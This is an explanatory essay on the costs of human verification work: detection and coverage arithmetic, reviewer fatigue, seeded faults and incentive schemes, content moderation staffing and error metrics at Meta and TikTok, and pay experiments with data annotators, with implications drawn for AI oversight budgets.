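# The labor economics of verification work and what it implies for AI oversight budgets

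## What checking work is and how to cost it

Verification work is paid human labor spent judging whether something already produced is correct, safe or within the rules. Content moderators do it when they decide whether a video may stay online, as do patent examiners, auditors, radiologists reading screening mammograms, and engineers who review a colleague's code before it goes live. Some people do little else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Quality Control Inspectors* profile lists 602,000 such jobs in the United States in 2025. Many others check work as part of a job with a different name, so no single occupational count includes all verification work.

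AI systems now produce text, software and recommendations faster than people can read them, so every organization that uses them has to decide how much of that output a person will check. An organization's oversight budget is the money and qualified human hours it has for this checking in a given period. How much checking the budget covers depends on factors that psychologists, engineers and economists have studied for decades, mostly in people who inspect suitcases, X-rays and machine parts.

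### What counts as checking

Writing or repairing a program is production, while reading it to decide whether it works is verification. Automated testing is related to verification, but running the tests uses computer time, and the human labor went into writing them. A person who examines a failed test to decide whether the failure matters is doing verification.

Measuring overall quality is the task people most often mistake for checking. Factories have long used acceptance sampling, in which an inspector draws a random sample from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch on the result. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that this method is for deciding whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not for estimating its quality. Estimating quality is cheap because a random sample of about 750 items is enough to measure a 2% fault rate to within a percentage point either way, whether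 the batch holds a hundred thousand items or a hundred million. But the faults in all the other items remain, so a company can know its AI system's error rate accurately and still ship nearly every error.

### One thousand items

Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 replies to customers, 20 of the drafts contain an error, and a checker reads a random 500.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
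| Checked and marked as faulty | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Checked and passed | 2 | 458 | 460 |
| Not checked | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The fault rate, which medical and psychological sources usually call prevalence, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. Coverage, the share of items that anyone checks, is 50%. The detection rate is the share of examined faulty items that the checker catches, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The 32 sound drafts that the checker marked as faulty are false alarms. Precision is the share of marked items that are faulty, here 8 of 40, or 20%.

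Of the twelve errors that reach customers, ten were in drafts nobody checked. Reading "80% detection" as the share of errors stopped overstates that share by a factor of two, because it is coverage times detection, or 40%. The precision figure makes the checker look worse than it is, since the checker correctly cleared 93% of the sound drafts. Precision is low because errors are so rare that even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real catches.

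### The arithmetic

Take *N* items, of which people check a share *s* at random. Each check takes *t* hours of someone who costs *w* an hour, the fault rate is *q* and the detection rate is *d*. Then:

- spending = *N* · *s* · *t* · *w*
- faults caught = *N* · *s* · *q* · *d*
- cost per caught fault = *t* · *w* / (*q* · *d*)

*N* and *s* cancel in the last line, so the cost per caught fault doesn't depend on coverage. Doubling coverage doubles both the total cost and the number of faults caught. This changes under risk-ranked review, which sends people the items that a model or rule scores as most likely to be faulty. *q* is then the fault rate among the items people actually see, so each caught fault costs little at the top of the list and more further down.

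Median pay for US quality control inspectors was $23.35 an hour in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A rate of $24 is a reasonable round figure, though a low one because employers also pay for benefits, training and a desk. At that rate, a 5-minute check costs $2, so the 500 checks in the table cost $1,000 and catch 8 faults, or $125 per caught fault. Each remaining fault costs more to find as the AI system improves. If the fault rate fell to 0.02% and the checker worked just as well, each caught fault would cost $12,500. The reading time per caught fault would rise from about 5 hours to about 520, or thirteen full working weeks. With an expert paid $120 an hour, the cost per caught fault would be five times as high in both cases.

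Whether $125 or $12,500 is too much to spend on catching a fault depends on what the fault would have cost if missed. Catching a clumsy sentence in a refund notice is not worth $12,500, but catching a wrong drug dose may be. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses this comparison to set a threshold fault rate, below which checking costs more than it saves.

The simple formula also leaves out the cost of resolving false alarms. If a senior colleague spends $15 of time on every marked item, the table's 40 marked drafts add $600, and the cost per caught fault rises from $125 to $200. In general, the added cost per caught fault is the cost of resolving one marked item divided by precision. At the 0.02% fault rate, if sound drafts set off false alarms as often as before, only about one marked item in 400 is faulty, and resolving the marked items adds about $6,100 to the cost of each caught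 fault.

### Why the detection rate is not a constant

The 80% in the example is typical. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, a panel paper by See, Drury and colleagues at US weapons laboratories and universities, gives 20% to 30% as the typical error rate for industrial inspection, with misses much more common than false alarms. That range goes back to a 1975 source. Error rates can fall to one in a thousand on very simple accept-or-reject tasks. For inspection with liquid penetrant, a dye that seeps into surface cracks, recent studies the panel cites found detection rates of around 50%.

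If *d* is treated as a fixed number, halving *t* also halves the cost per caught fault, which makes faster checking look better. In practice, a hurried checker catches less. Suppose that a checker catches 80% of faults when spending 5 minutes per item but only 55% when spending 2.5 minutes. (Lijo assumes diminishing returns of this general kind, as do Bartolucci and Vivo (2026) in *Queue & AI*.) Over 1,000 checked items with 20 faults, the fast checker costs $1,000 and catches 11, at $91 each. The slow checker costs $2,000 and catches 16, at $125 each. The fast checker costs less per caught fault but misses nine faults instead of four, and catching the extra five costs $200 each. It is therefore dangerous to manage by cost per caught fault without also looking at the number of missed faults.

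Four different things pull *d* down, and discussions of "reviewer fatigue" tend to run them together. They call for different remedies.

**Too little time per item** can keep the checker from reaching the faulty part or from thinking it through. More time helps up to a point, but See and colleagues report that too little inspection time leads to missed defects and too much leads to false alarms.

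**Long hours on the task.** Checkers can get worse over a shift even when they have ample time for each item. In laboratory studies published from 1948 on, Norman Mackworth had people watch for occasional brief signals, and their detection rate fell after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review the 75 years of research that followed in *The vigilance decrement*. Psychologists still dispute what declines. Tired observers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, see as well as before but become reluctant to report anything doubtful, or stop looking for a while. The difference matters to employers because a reluctant checker also raises fewer false alarms, and so can look more precise as the shift goes on. See and colleagues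 cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection.

**Rare faults.** People miss things they seldom see. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers in the laboratory can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in a tenth of the items or fewer. When researchers mixed a common target and a rare one in the same session, so that alertness had to be the same for both, people generally still missed the rare one more. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* takes this as evidence that boredom, the previous cause, cannot be the whole explanation. Mackworth's signals were also fleeting, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist chooses to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Rarity raises the cost of each catch because it lowers *q* and may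 also lower *d*. If detection falls from 80% to 60% at the 0.02% fault rate, the cost per catch rises from $12,500 to $16,700.

**Weak reasons to try hard.** Checking carefully is tiring and slow, and the checker may gain nothing by it. Mackworth's exhortations failed, which suggests that effort and fatigue are separate problems. Checkers who are willing to try still get worse as they tire, and even a rested checker may not bother. The causes can also reinforce one another. A quota reduces the time available for each item, and Bartolucci and Vivo argue that a reviewer facing a long queue checks less for rational reasons.

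### The employer cannot see effort

A checker who reads an item closely and finds nothing wrong writes the same "pass" as one who never opened it. At a fault rate of 0.02%, passing everything unread gives the right verdict 9,998 times in 10,000, and a supervisor who rechecks a hundred of those passes will almost certainly find nothing wrong. Throughput, the number of items a checker decides per hour or per shift, is easy to count, but measuring it makes the problem worse because the careless checker scores higher. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes the same problem at the level of an institution, where reviewers with more work than they can handle go on approving items and reporting throughput as before, and the review appears to work from outside.

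David Rahman's *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (2010) explains why ordinary pay schemes fail here. In its opening example, a restaurant owner, Ann, hires Bob to count the till each night and report any mismatch with the bills. If she pays a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, Bob will make that report without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie, but also no reason to count. Rahman proposes that Ann sometimes secretly take money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't, so he has to count to know which report she will pay for.

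The money that Ann takes is a seeded fault, a known fault placed among real items to measure whether checkers catch it. US airport screening software does this digitally by projecting images of guns and explosives into X-rays of real passengers' bags, and the operator has to call for a search.

Seeding is the only cheap way to estimate *d*, because the estimate requires a set of faults known to be present. At a 0.02% fault rate, an employer would need 500,000 items to get a hundred natural faults, and would still have to find the ones the checker missed. If the employer instead plants a hundred faults and the checker catches 80, the estimated detection rate is 80%, with a margin of roughly 8 points either way.

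Seeding is harder to get right as an incentive. A checker who passes everything blind loses out only on the seeded items, so if one item in a hundred is seeded, the reward for catching it has to be worth at least a hundred times the effort of a single check. Rahman acknowledges that the payments his scheme needs can grow without limit as tests become rarer, and that real employers may face a limit on what they can pay. Seeding also fails if someone who knows about the test tells the checker.

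Seeds must also be convincing. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied people paid to judge which of two AI answers is better. According to their theory, a seeded question needs an answer known with certainty and must look like the ordinary questions. They tested this on 90 annotators, comparing lifelike questions with blatant ones that stated which option to pick. The lifelike questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones more sharply. This is good evidence that seeds can measure accuracy, but weaker evidence that they make anyone work harder, since the experimenters grouped annotators by the annotators' own answers. Questions with certain answers are also likely to be the easy ones, so a detection rate measured on them probably overstates how well the checker does on hard cases. Liu and colleagues also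 show mathematically that annotators who know about the test will ease off until they are just above the pass mark. Luck then affects who gets the bonus more than textbook statistics would suggest, and adding seeds reduces its effect only slowly.

Even a well-funded program can get this wrong. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a review by the US Congress's audit office, found the records of projected threat images too incomplete to describe national trends. In a separate program, role players carried prohibited items through checkpoints to test screeners. The Transportation Security Administration itself concluded in 2015 that earlier pass rates from these tests had probably overstated screeners' performance.

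The other common remedy is a second check by another person. In the running example, two independent checkers who each catch 80% of faults would together catch 96%. The second pass over 1,000 items costs another $2,000 and finds 3.2 more faults on average, or $625 per extra fault. The real cost per extra fault is usually higher, because checkers are rarely independent and tend to find the same faults hard.

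Paying two checkers for agreeing can reward careless work, though it avoids the need for a known right answer. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, use the example of students who grade one another's essays. Two graders can agree by reading closely, or with less work by both glancing at length and formatting. They prove that no payment rule in a broad class that uses only the graders' own reports can guarantee that honest effort is the most rewarding arrangement for everyone. In their model, it works better to occasionally compare a grade with a trusted expert's, pay the grader for matching it, and pay a flat amount the rest of the time. Also rewarding graders for agreeing with each other increases the number of expert checks needed. The budget therefore has to include some expensive, trusted checking, although it can cover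 a small share of the items.

### Scalable oversight

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise AI whose work they could not judge well or fast enough unaided. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the difficulty to AI agents that act faster than a person can review or work outside the reviewer's expertise. Faster agents produce more items to check, and unfamiliar work lowers *d* or forces the employer to hire someone with a higher *w*. The proposed methods, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, change what the person reviews, but the person's time must still be paid for, so the same arithmetic applies. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI agents together with their human reviewers, credits this literature with the idea that supervision is a costly resource with a budget. According to *Dependable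 Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), *READY or Not* found that two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2% and 29.6% of their work to reach the same 76% reliability. Over a million tasks a year, at five minutes and $2 a review, that gap comes to 8,000 hours and $192,000.

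## Content moderation at Meta and TikTok

In content moderation, the fault is a post, video or account that breaks the platform's rules, and a false alarm is the removal of a permitted post. EU law requires the largest platforms to publish figures on their moderation staff and removals, so outsiders can see some of the economics of this work.

### From queue to decision

When someone reports a video, it joins a queue with material that software has flagged. A moderator opens it, compares it with the platform's rules and chooses an action, such as leaving it alone, removing it or down-ranking it (showing it to fewer people). Another reviewer may later recheck the decision as part of a quality sample, and a user who disagrees can appeal.

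Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025), in *To let content be or not be*, interviewed 16 moderators in India about how they make moderation decisions. The moderators handled posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East. They routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, according to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). That leaves about 19 seconds per item without breaks, or 17 with an hour of breaks. The platforms also expected at least 95% accuracy, according to an article by the researchers that Glasswings reposted as *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* (2025).

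A 95% accuracy target allows 75 wrong decisions in a shift of 1,500 items, and the share of violations caught depends on which decisions are wrong. If 300 of the items break the rules, a moderator can miss 75 of them, remove nothing by mistake and still meet the target while catching only 75% of violations.

Moderators beyond these 16 people also face time pressure. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without* describes separate fieldwork in India, with 38 interviews of moderators, contracting companies, trade unions and others. Moderators there also had targets for both quantity and quality, and often had to make decisions within a few seconds.

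Moderators' pay is harder to establish than their pace of work. Tania Chatterjee, who led the interview study, calls them low-paid and wants platforms to disclose what they spend on human moderation. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reported that Meta and TikTok generally hire moderators through outsourcing firms. These firms compete for contracts, and the work is easy to move between countries. Mark Graham of the labor research group Fairwork told the Bureau that the result is "a race to the bottom" on wages and conditions. In the United States, Techdirt's *Before Demanding Internet Companies 'Hire More Moderators'* (2019) had already argued that demands for a spotless Facebook encouraged rushed hiring into work that left moderators anxious and depressed.

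The quota also influences which decision a moderator reaches. On some of the platforms in the Indian study, removing a post took two steps and down-ranking it took four, and moderators were more likely to remove problematic posts. If each step takes two seconds, the two extra steps use a fifth of the time available for the item. Through screen sharing, Chatterjee also saw moderators take the quick cases first and leave the complicated ones waiting. They relied on tools that pick out banned words, because judging a post in context is slower, and as a result they left harmful posts up and removed harmless ones.

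The quota pushes even conscientious moderators toward the fast option. A hard case counts the same as an easy one, so a moderator who spends a minute on it has to rush or skip two others. Some of the remedies are cheap. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest giving every enforcement action the same number of steps, sorting queues by type of violation and making the rulebook easy to consult. Halving the quota would probably help too, but it would double the labor cost of every decision.

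Sixteen interviews can establish that moderators take these shortcuts and why. They can't show how common the shortcuts are, how many wrong decisions result, whether moderators elsewhere behave the same way, or how much accuracy would improve with more time. To measure the effect of more time, a platform would have to give randomly chosen moderators a lower quota and compare their decisions with those of other moderators on the same posts.

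### What Meta's error figures measure

Meta checks its own enforcement by having people label a sample of actions as right or wrong. According to Meta's *Precision metric*, two people may label the same action, with a third to break ties. Meta acknowledges that labelers make mistakes and that the sample does not yet cover every kind of enforcement.

Meta uses "enforcement precision" to mean the share of its removals that were correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta prefers to stress that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. But people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so a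 rate just under 0.1% could mean more than a hundred million wrongful removals.

Precision doesn't account for missed violations. If Meta removes 1,000 posts and 910 of them broke the rules, its precision is 91% whether it missed a hundred other violating posts or a hundred thousand. A platform can raise its precision by removing only the blatant cases. Something similar may have happened in early 2025, after Meta changed its rules to allow more speech. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reported that Meta had halved its mistakes and removed less content overall, while violent content, bullying and harassment on Facebook increased.

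Meta estimates what it misses by having people label samples of content. It reports the share that breaks each rule, called prevalence, which is a fault rate for what remains on the platform. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the labelers. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured rate rose for nudity and violent content on both Facebook and Instagram, and for bullying on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better reviewer training and improved workflows. Better-trained labelers recognize violations they would previously have passed, so the measured rate can rise even if users' behavior stays the same.

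Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows the rate for adult nudity on Instagram rising from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025, and Meta again attributed the rise to training. If the later figure is right and nothing else changed, the earlier labelers were missing about a third of the violations. But violations are so rare that wrongly marking just 3 in every 10,000 acceptable posts would produce a rise of the same size. Meta's explanation is plausible, but the published rates don't show whether labelers caught more real violations or wrongly marked more acceptable posts.

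The 2026 figures are even harder to interpret. Facebook's nudity rate fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta credits large language models with closing gaps in enforcement. But in March Meta said it was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. Meta therefore changed how it removes posts and how it counts the remaining ones at about the same time. If the enforcement and measurement models miss the same kinds of posts, the measured rate falls even though those posts are still there. Meta could test for this by using each new measurement system to relabel a fixed set of posts that experts have already judged.

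### Why overturned appeals overstate the error rate

Users in the EU can contest a platform's moderation decisions with the platform itself. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) gives the European Commission's totals for the law's first two years. Users contested 165 million decisions, and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or about 30%.

The share of appealed decisions that are overturned overstates a platform's error rate, because people who think a decision was unfair are more likely to appeal than people who know they broke the rules. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts with 91% precision, so 90 removals (9%) are wrong. If 30 of those 90 users appeal, along with 70 of the 910 whose posts broke the rules, an appeals team that makes no mistakes will overturn 30 of 100 cases, or 30%. The number of overturned decisions, however, understates the number of mistakes,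 because the other 60 wrong removals are never appealed.

The figures from outside bodies come from an even narrower selection. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent organization that reviews disputes under the EU law and issues non-binding decisions. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026, when the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were within its scope, and it decided nearly 10,300. It could review the content in 2,907 of these cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. In the other 7,378, the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre found for the user by default. Counting the defaults as platform errors gives an error rate of 88%, which mostly measures platforms' failure to hand over material.

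Even the 59% depends heavily on what people chose to complain about. Nearly half of the reviewed cases concerned posts that users had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up, and the Centre overturned 70% of those decisions. It overturned 52% of content removals and only about a third of account suspensions. But platforms supplied content in so few suspension cases that the Centre decided fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible disputes on their merits. Nobody outside the platforms knows whether the suspensions it couldn't review this way were better or worse decisions.

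Appeals are more useful for finding where errors cluster. The Centre overturned 65 of 100 removals under platforms' rules on restricted goods and services, which is a good reason to draw a random sample of those removals. The Centre took an average of 65 days to issue a decision, by which time restoring a post may be of little use to the person who wrote it.

The EU's underlying data also have faults. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined eight large platforms and found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at every one. They also cite earlier work that found Facebook, Instagram and X reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their periodic reports but did not label the corresponding decisions as fully automated in the EU's public database.

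### What people and models cost

*AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) is an unusually direct comparison of human and machine checking costs. The researchers work for Zefr, a brand safety company, which helps advertisers avoid appearing next to unsuitable videos. They tested 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram in three categories: drugs, alcohol and tobacco; death, injury and military conflict; and children's content. Professional reviewers watched up to the first 60 seconds of each video. The models received the same material and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video featured alcohol.

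Of the 1,500 videos, 823 belonged to the category in question and 677 did not. The error counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

| | Total cost | Risky videos missed | Safe videos marked as risky | Cost per risky video caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | $974 | 25 | 13 | $1.22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $56 | 19 | 154 | $0.07 |
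| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | $28 | 39 | 117 | $0.04 |
| GPT-4o | $419 | 143 | 47 | $0.62 |

Human review cost 65 cents a video, and Flash-Lite cost less than 2 cents. The Gemini models missed about as many risky videos as people did but raised roughly ten times as many false alarms. More expensive models were not reliably better. GPT-4o cost 15 times as much as Flash-Lite and missed more than three times as many risky videos, and GPT-4o-mini slightly outscored GPT-4o overall for $25.

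Levi and colleagues suggest using a model as a first filter, with people reviewing what it marks. The saving depends on the fault rate, which was very high in their test set, at 55%. On that set, having people recheck everything Flash-Lite marked would bring the total cost to about $610, 37% less than human review alone. If only 1% of videos were risky and the error rates stayed the same, human review alone would cost about $65,000 for 100,000 videos. Flash-Lite would cost $1,850 and mark about 18,000 videos, of which only one in 19 would be risky, and rechecking them would cost another $11,700. The saving would rise to almost 80%, but most of the remaining cost would come from people rechecking false alarms.

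The accuracy gap in this study deserves less weight than the costs, because all the models date from 2024 or early 2025 and much stronger ones have replaced them. The scoring also favored people, since the models were scored against the reviewers' own labels, with corrections from a senior colleague who checked a sample. Errors that all the models share may be more lasting, and adding a second model would not catch them. All six models marked a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, apparently because of the word "addiction", and the models generally did worse outside English.

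The $974 covers only review time at an hourly rate. It leaves out recruitment and training, which an employer pays for again whenever a moderator leaves. If a moderator needs four weeks of paid training and quits after six months, training accounts for 15% of the wages, compared with 4% for one who stays two years. Distress may be one reason moderators leave. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators at contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines and studied a smaller US group. In both samples, about a quarter scored above the cutoff for probable post-traumatic stress disorder and more than 40% scored above the cutoff for depression. Gauthier and colleagues recommend limits on daily exposure to distressing material, which would also mean hiring more people for the same queue.

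### The move to AI

TikTok reported 6,354 moderators covering the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its report for the first half of 2026, a fall of 41%, according to Social Media Today (2026). The later figure is 64 higher than in the second half of 2025, so the cuts have at least paused. In the first half of 2026 TikTok removed about 104 million uploads, 94.1% of them without human review.

That percentage covers only removals, not all the moderation work that software now does or the items that people review and decide to keep. The removals that software handles alone are likely to be the easy ones. Research cited by HIIG, a German internet research institute, finds that the cases left for people are often the most complex and distressing. If 940 of 1,000 items take a person ten seconds each and the other 60 take three minutes each, automating the 940 removes 94% of the decisions but less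 than half of the working hours, and the remaining job is harder to staff.

TikTok has also published accuracy figures for its automated decisions. Euronews (2024) reported a rate of 99.1% for video and ads in October 2024, and Social Media Today reported that TikTok had confirmed 97.6% of automated decisions as correct in the second half of 2025. TikTok may have measured the two rates differently, so they don't establish a decline. If 2.4% of the automated removals in early 2026 were wrong, that would be about 2.3 million uploads in six months.

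In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). These vendors have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also covered languages spoken by 98% of people online; Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each system with its most experienced reviewers and deploys it only once it has consistently outperformed current methods.

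By June 2026 language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year, as Wallace (2026) reported in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, citing the Financial Times. The Financial Times also reported that Meta expected to save billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Meta disputes that cost is the reason and points to quality, saying that in its tests the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

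Taken at face value, these gains are modest. If people get 9 removals in 100 wrong, 13% fewer mistakes means about 8. If people find 60 violations in 100, 10% more means 66. These gains are also averages, and they are far smaller than the March results for sexual solicitation, so the models must be doing much less well in other categories and may be worse than people in some. It is also unclear how much time the people in the comparison had. If a model beats a moderator who has 19 seconds per item, that is a good reason to replace the moderator, but it doesn't show that the model beats a person who has two minutes.

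In November 2026, Meta's employees gave the Guardian a much darker account, which Dupré (2026) summarized in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. They said that the AI systems handle nuance poorly, particularly outside English, and often remove posts they shouldn't. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size, and users found it harder to get a mistake fixed. Employees mostly hear about the cases that go wrong, so their complaints, like appeals, can't establish an error rate. But the complaints are compatible with Meta's averages, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall while making more in a language such as Amharic. A wrong removal also does more harm when nobody is available to reverse it.

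Reports conflict on whether users can appeal to a person. Meta said in March that people would keep playing a key role in appeals against disabled accounts. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that users whose accounts were wrongly deleted often had no way to appeal except to more AI. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* says that Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals. If hurried reviewers tended to choose whatever was quickest, a model trained to match them would learn the same tendency and would look accurate when scored against their decisions.

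Publishing the tests would settle some of this. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and less harm to reviewers. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also urged Meta to share results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones, differences that a single average of 13% can't show.

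Some mistakes also do far more harm than others. On October 17, 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. A precision figure would count this the same as a wrongly deleted holiday photo. The same month, Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally, after President Lula's campaign complained that Meta was restricting his posts. Meta blamed technical errors and gave the court a list of 17 measures, Wallace reports. One was human review of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Meta can easily afford that for two presidential campaigns, but extending it to every user would require many of the reviewers it is replacing.

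## Data annotation: pay, incentives and steady quality

The decisions that Meta used for training came from its moderators' ordinary work. AI developers also pay people to produce labels and judgments specifically for AI, work known as data annotation. Annotators outline objects in photographs, transcribe speech, write captions and choose the better of two chatbot answers. Developers use the results to train models and build benchmarks. The work includes production, such as writing a caption, and verification, such as deciding whether a caption is true.

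Many experiments on annotators' pay took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. Buyers post tasks with a price, and workers choose which to accept. A buyer who rejects the work pays nothing, and the rejection lowers the worker's approval rating, which other buyers use to screen applicants.

### Why agreement is not correctness

Checking whether annotators agree is a cheap way to measure quality. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) studied a project in which workers wrote questions and answers about photographs. Three workers then voted on whether each question and answer fitted the photograph, and the majority vote counted as the truth.

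Regular voters matched the majority 88% to 89% of the time, but that rate is inflated because a voter's own vote is one of the three counted. If all three voted by coin toss, each would still match the majority 75% of the time. The majority accepted roughly 88% of the answers, so a worker who approved every answer without reading it would have scored about as well as the average voter.

The majority verdicts were much better than these individual scores suggest. Hata and colleagues judged 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the majority on 98.2%. They also had new workers vote on 15,000 items six months later, and 99.3% of the verdicts stayed the same. Only the first check is evidence of correctness, since workers who share a misconception will make the same mistake again.

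When the work needs expertise, untrained workers are likely to share misconceptions, so three of them could easily agree and all be wrong. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, asked untrained workers to describe short videos. Some called any high viewpoint a "bird's-eye view", a term filmmakers reserve for a camera pointing straight down. Another described an ordinary building as a circular tower because a fisheye lens had bent its outline.

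Sometimes there is no correct answer. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), 32 professional annotators judged which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or less harmful, with "neutral" as a third option. Annotators departed from the consensus on 20% of the harmlessness items and 23% of the helpfulness items. Some of this disagreement came from personal style. Among the ten people who did both tasks, a small sample, those who often chose "neutral" on one tended to do so on the other (a correlation of 0.73). Someone who chooses "neutral" more often isn't necessarily making more mistakes. Taking a majority vote makes such a dataset look consistent by discarding real differences of opinion.

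Known-answer questions, the annotation industry's version of seeded faults, let a buyer check an annotator's work without relying on other annotators. In a later experiment, Hata and colleagues put three in every batch of 58 questions, drawn from a stock of 11,290 so that workers couldn't memorize them. One paired the caption "A very tall sailboat" with a photograph of a woman in a white dress. Questions this easy can't measure performance on hard cases, so the buyer also needs an expert to recheck some of the work.

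### Paying more for the same task

The best-known experiments on annotators' pay are by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2009). They paid workers a fixed amount for each completed task and let them do as many as they liked, as Yin, Chen and Sun (2013) describe in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*. One task was to sort shuffled traffic-camera images into chronological order. Better-paid workers completed more tasks but were no more accurate.

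Yin and colleagues find it unsurprising that a higher rate didn't improve the work, because a worker who earns the same amount for every acceptable answer does better by finishing quickly and starting the next task. Mason and Watts emphasized a different cause. Better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than anyone else. Mason and Watts also found that a quota scheme, which pays for reaching a set amount of work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

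The Pennsylvania Gazette, reporting on a talk by Watts, said that participants were also promised a bonus for accuracy, which had no measurable effect, and that poor workers turned in more mediocre work. This differs from Yin and colleagues' description of the payments, which is safer to rely on because it comes from researchers discussing the published paper. If the Gazette is right, the experiment is also evidence against accuracy bonuses, at least for that task.

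### Paying for correct answers

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, directly compared higher pay with pay for accuracy. They asked 1,000 workers to proofread articles of 500 to 700 words, each with 20 planted typos. They offered everyone 50 cents. A random third could earn another $1 by finding at least 75% of the typos that other workers had found, a third received the extra $1 regardless, and the rest got no bonus.

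Under normal acceptance rules, the accuracy bonus and the unconditional dollar each led workers to find 1.3 more typos on average. The result for the unconditional dollar was contrary to what Mason and Watts had found. The accuracy bonus cost less because not everyone earned it. It raised the average payment from $0.50 to $0.97, which works out to 36 cents per additional typo found, compared with 77 cents for the unconditional dollar.

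Ho and colleagues suspected that unconditional pay helped because workers feared having their work rejected. To test this, they told half of the workers in each group that finding a single typo would guarantee the basic payment. The guarantee reduced the number of typos found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus, but made no significant difference among those promised the accuracy bonus, presumably because they still had a reason to keep looking.

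Their model of a worker's choice makes the argument precise. A worker picks a quality level *x* to maximize

*p* · A(*x*) + *b* · B(*x*) − *c*(*x*)

where *p* is the basic payment, *b* is the bonus and *c*(*x*) is the cost of working that well. A(*x*) and B(*x*) are the worker's own estimates of the chances of receiving each payment. If better work improves the chance of acceptance, raising *p* makes care more worthwhile. If acceptance is certain, A is always 1, and raising *p* has no effect on the best choice of *x*.

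This can't be the whole explanation. The published averages imply that the unconditional dollar raised the number of typos found by about 1.5 even among workers with guaranteed acceptance, where the model predicts no effect. Perhaps these workers didn't fully believe the guarantee, or perhaps generous pay made them willing to try harder. Ho and colleagues used a different task to test whether a pleasant surprise was responsible, and found that workers did about equally well whether they learned of the extra dollar before or after accepting. This is evidence against surprise, but workers may still have tried harder out of goodwill.

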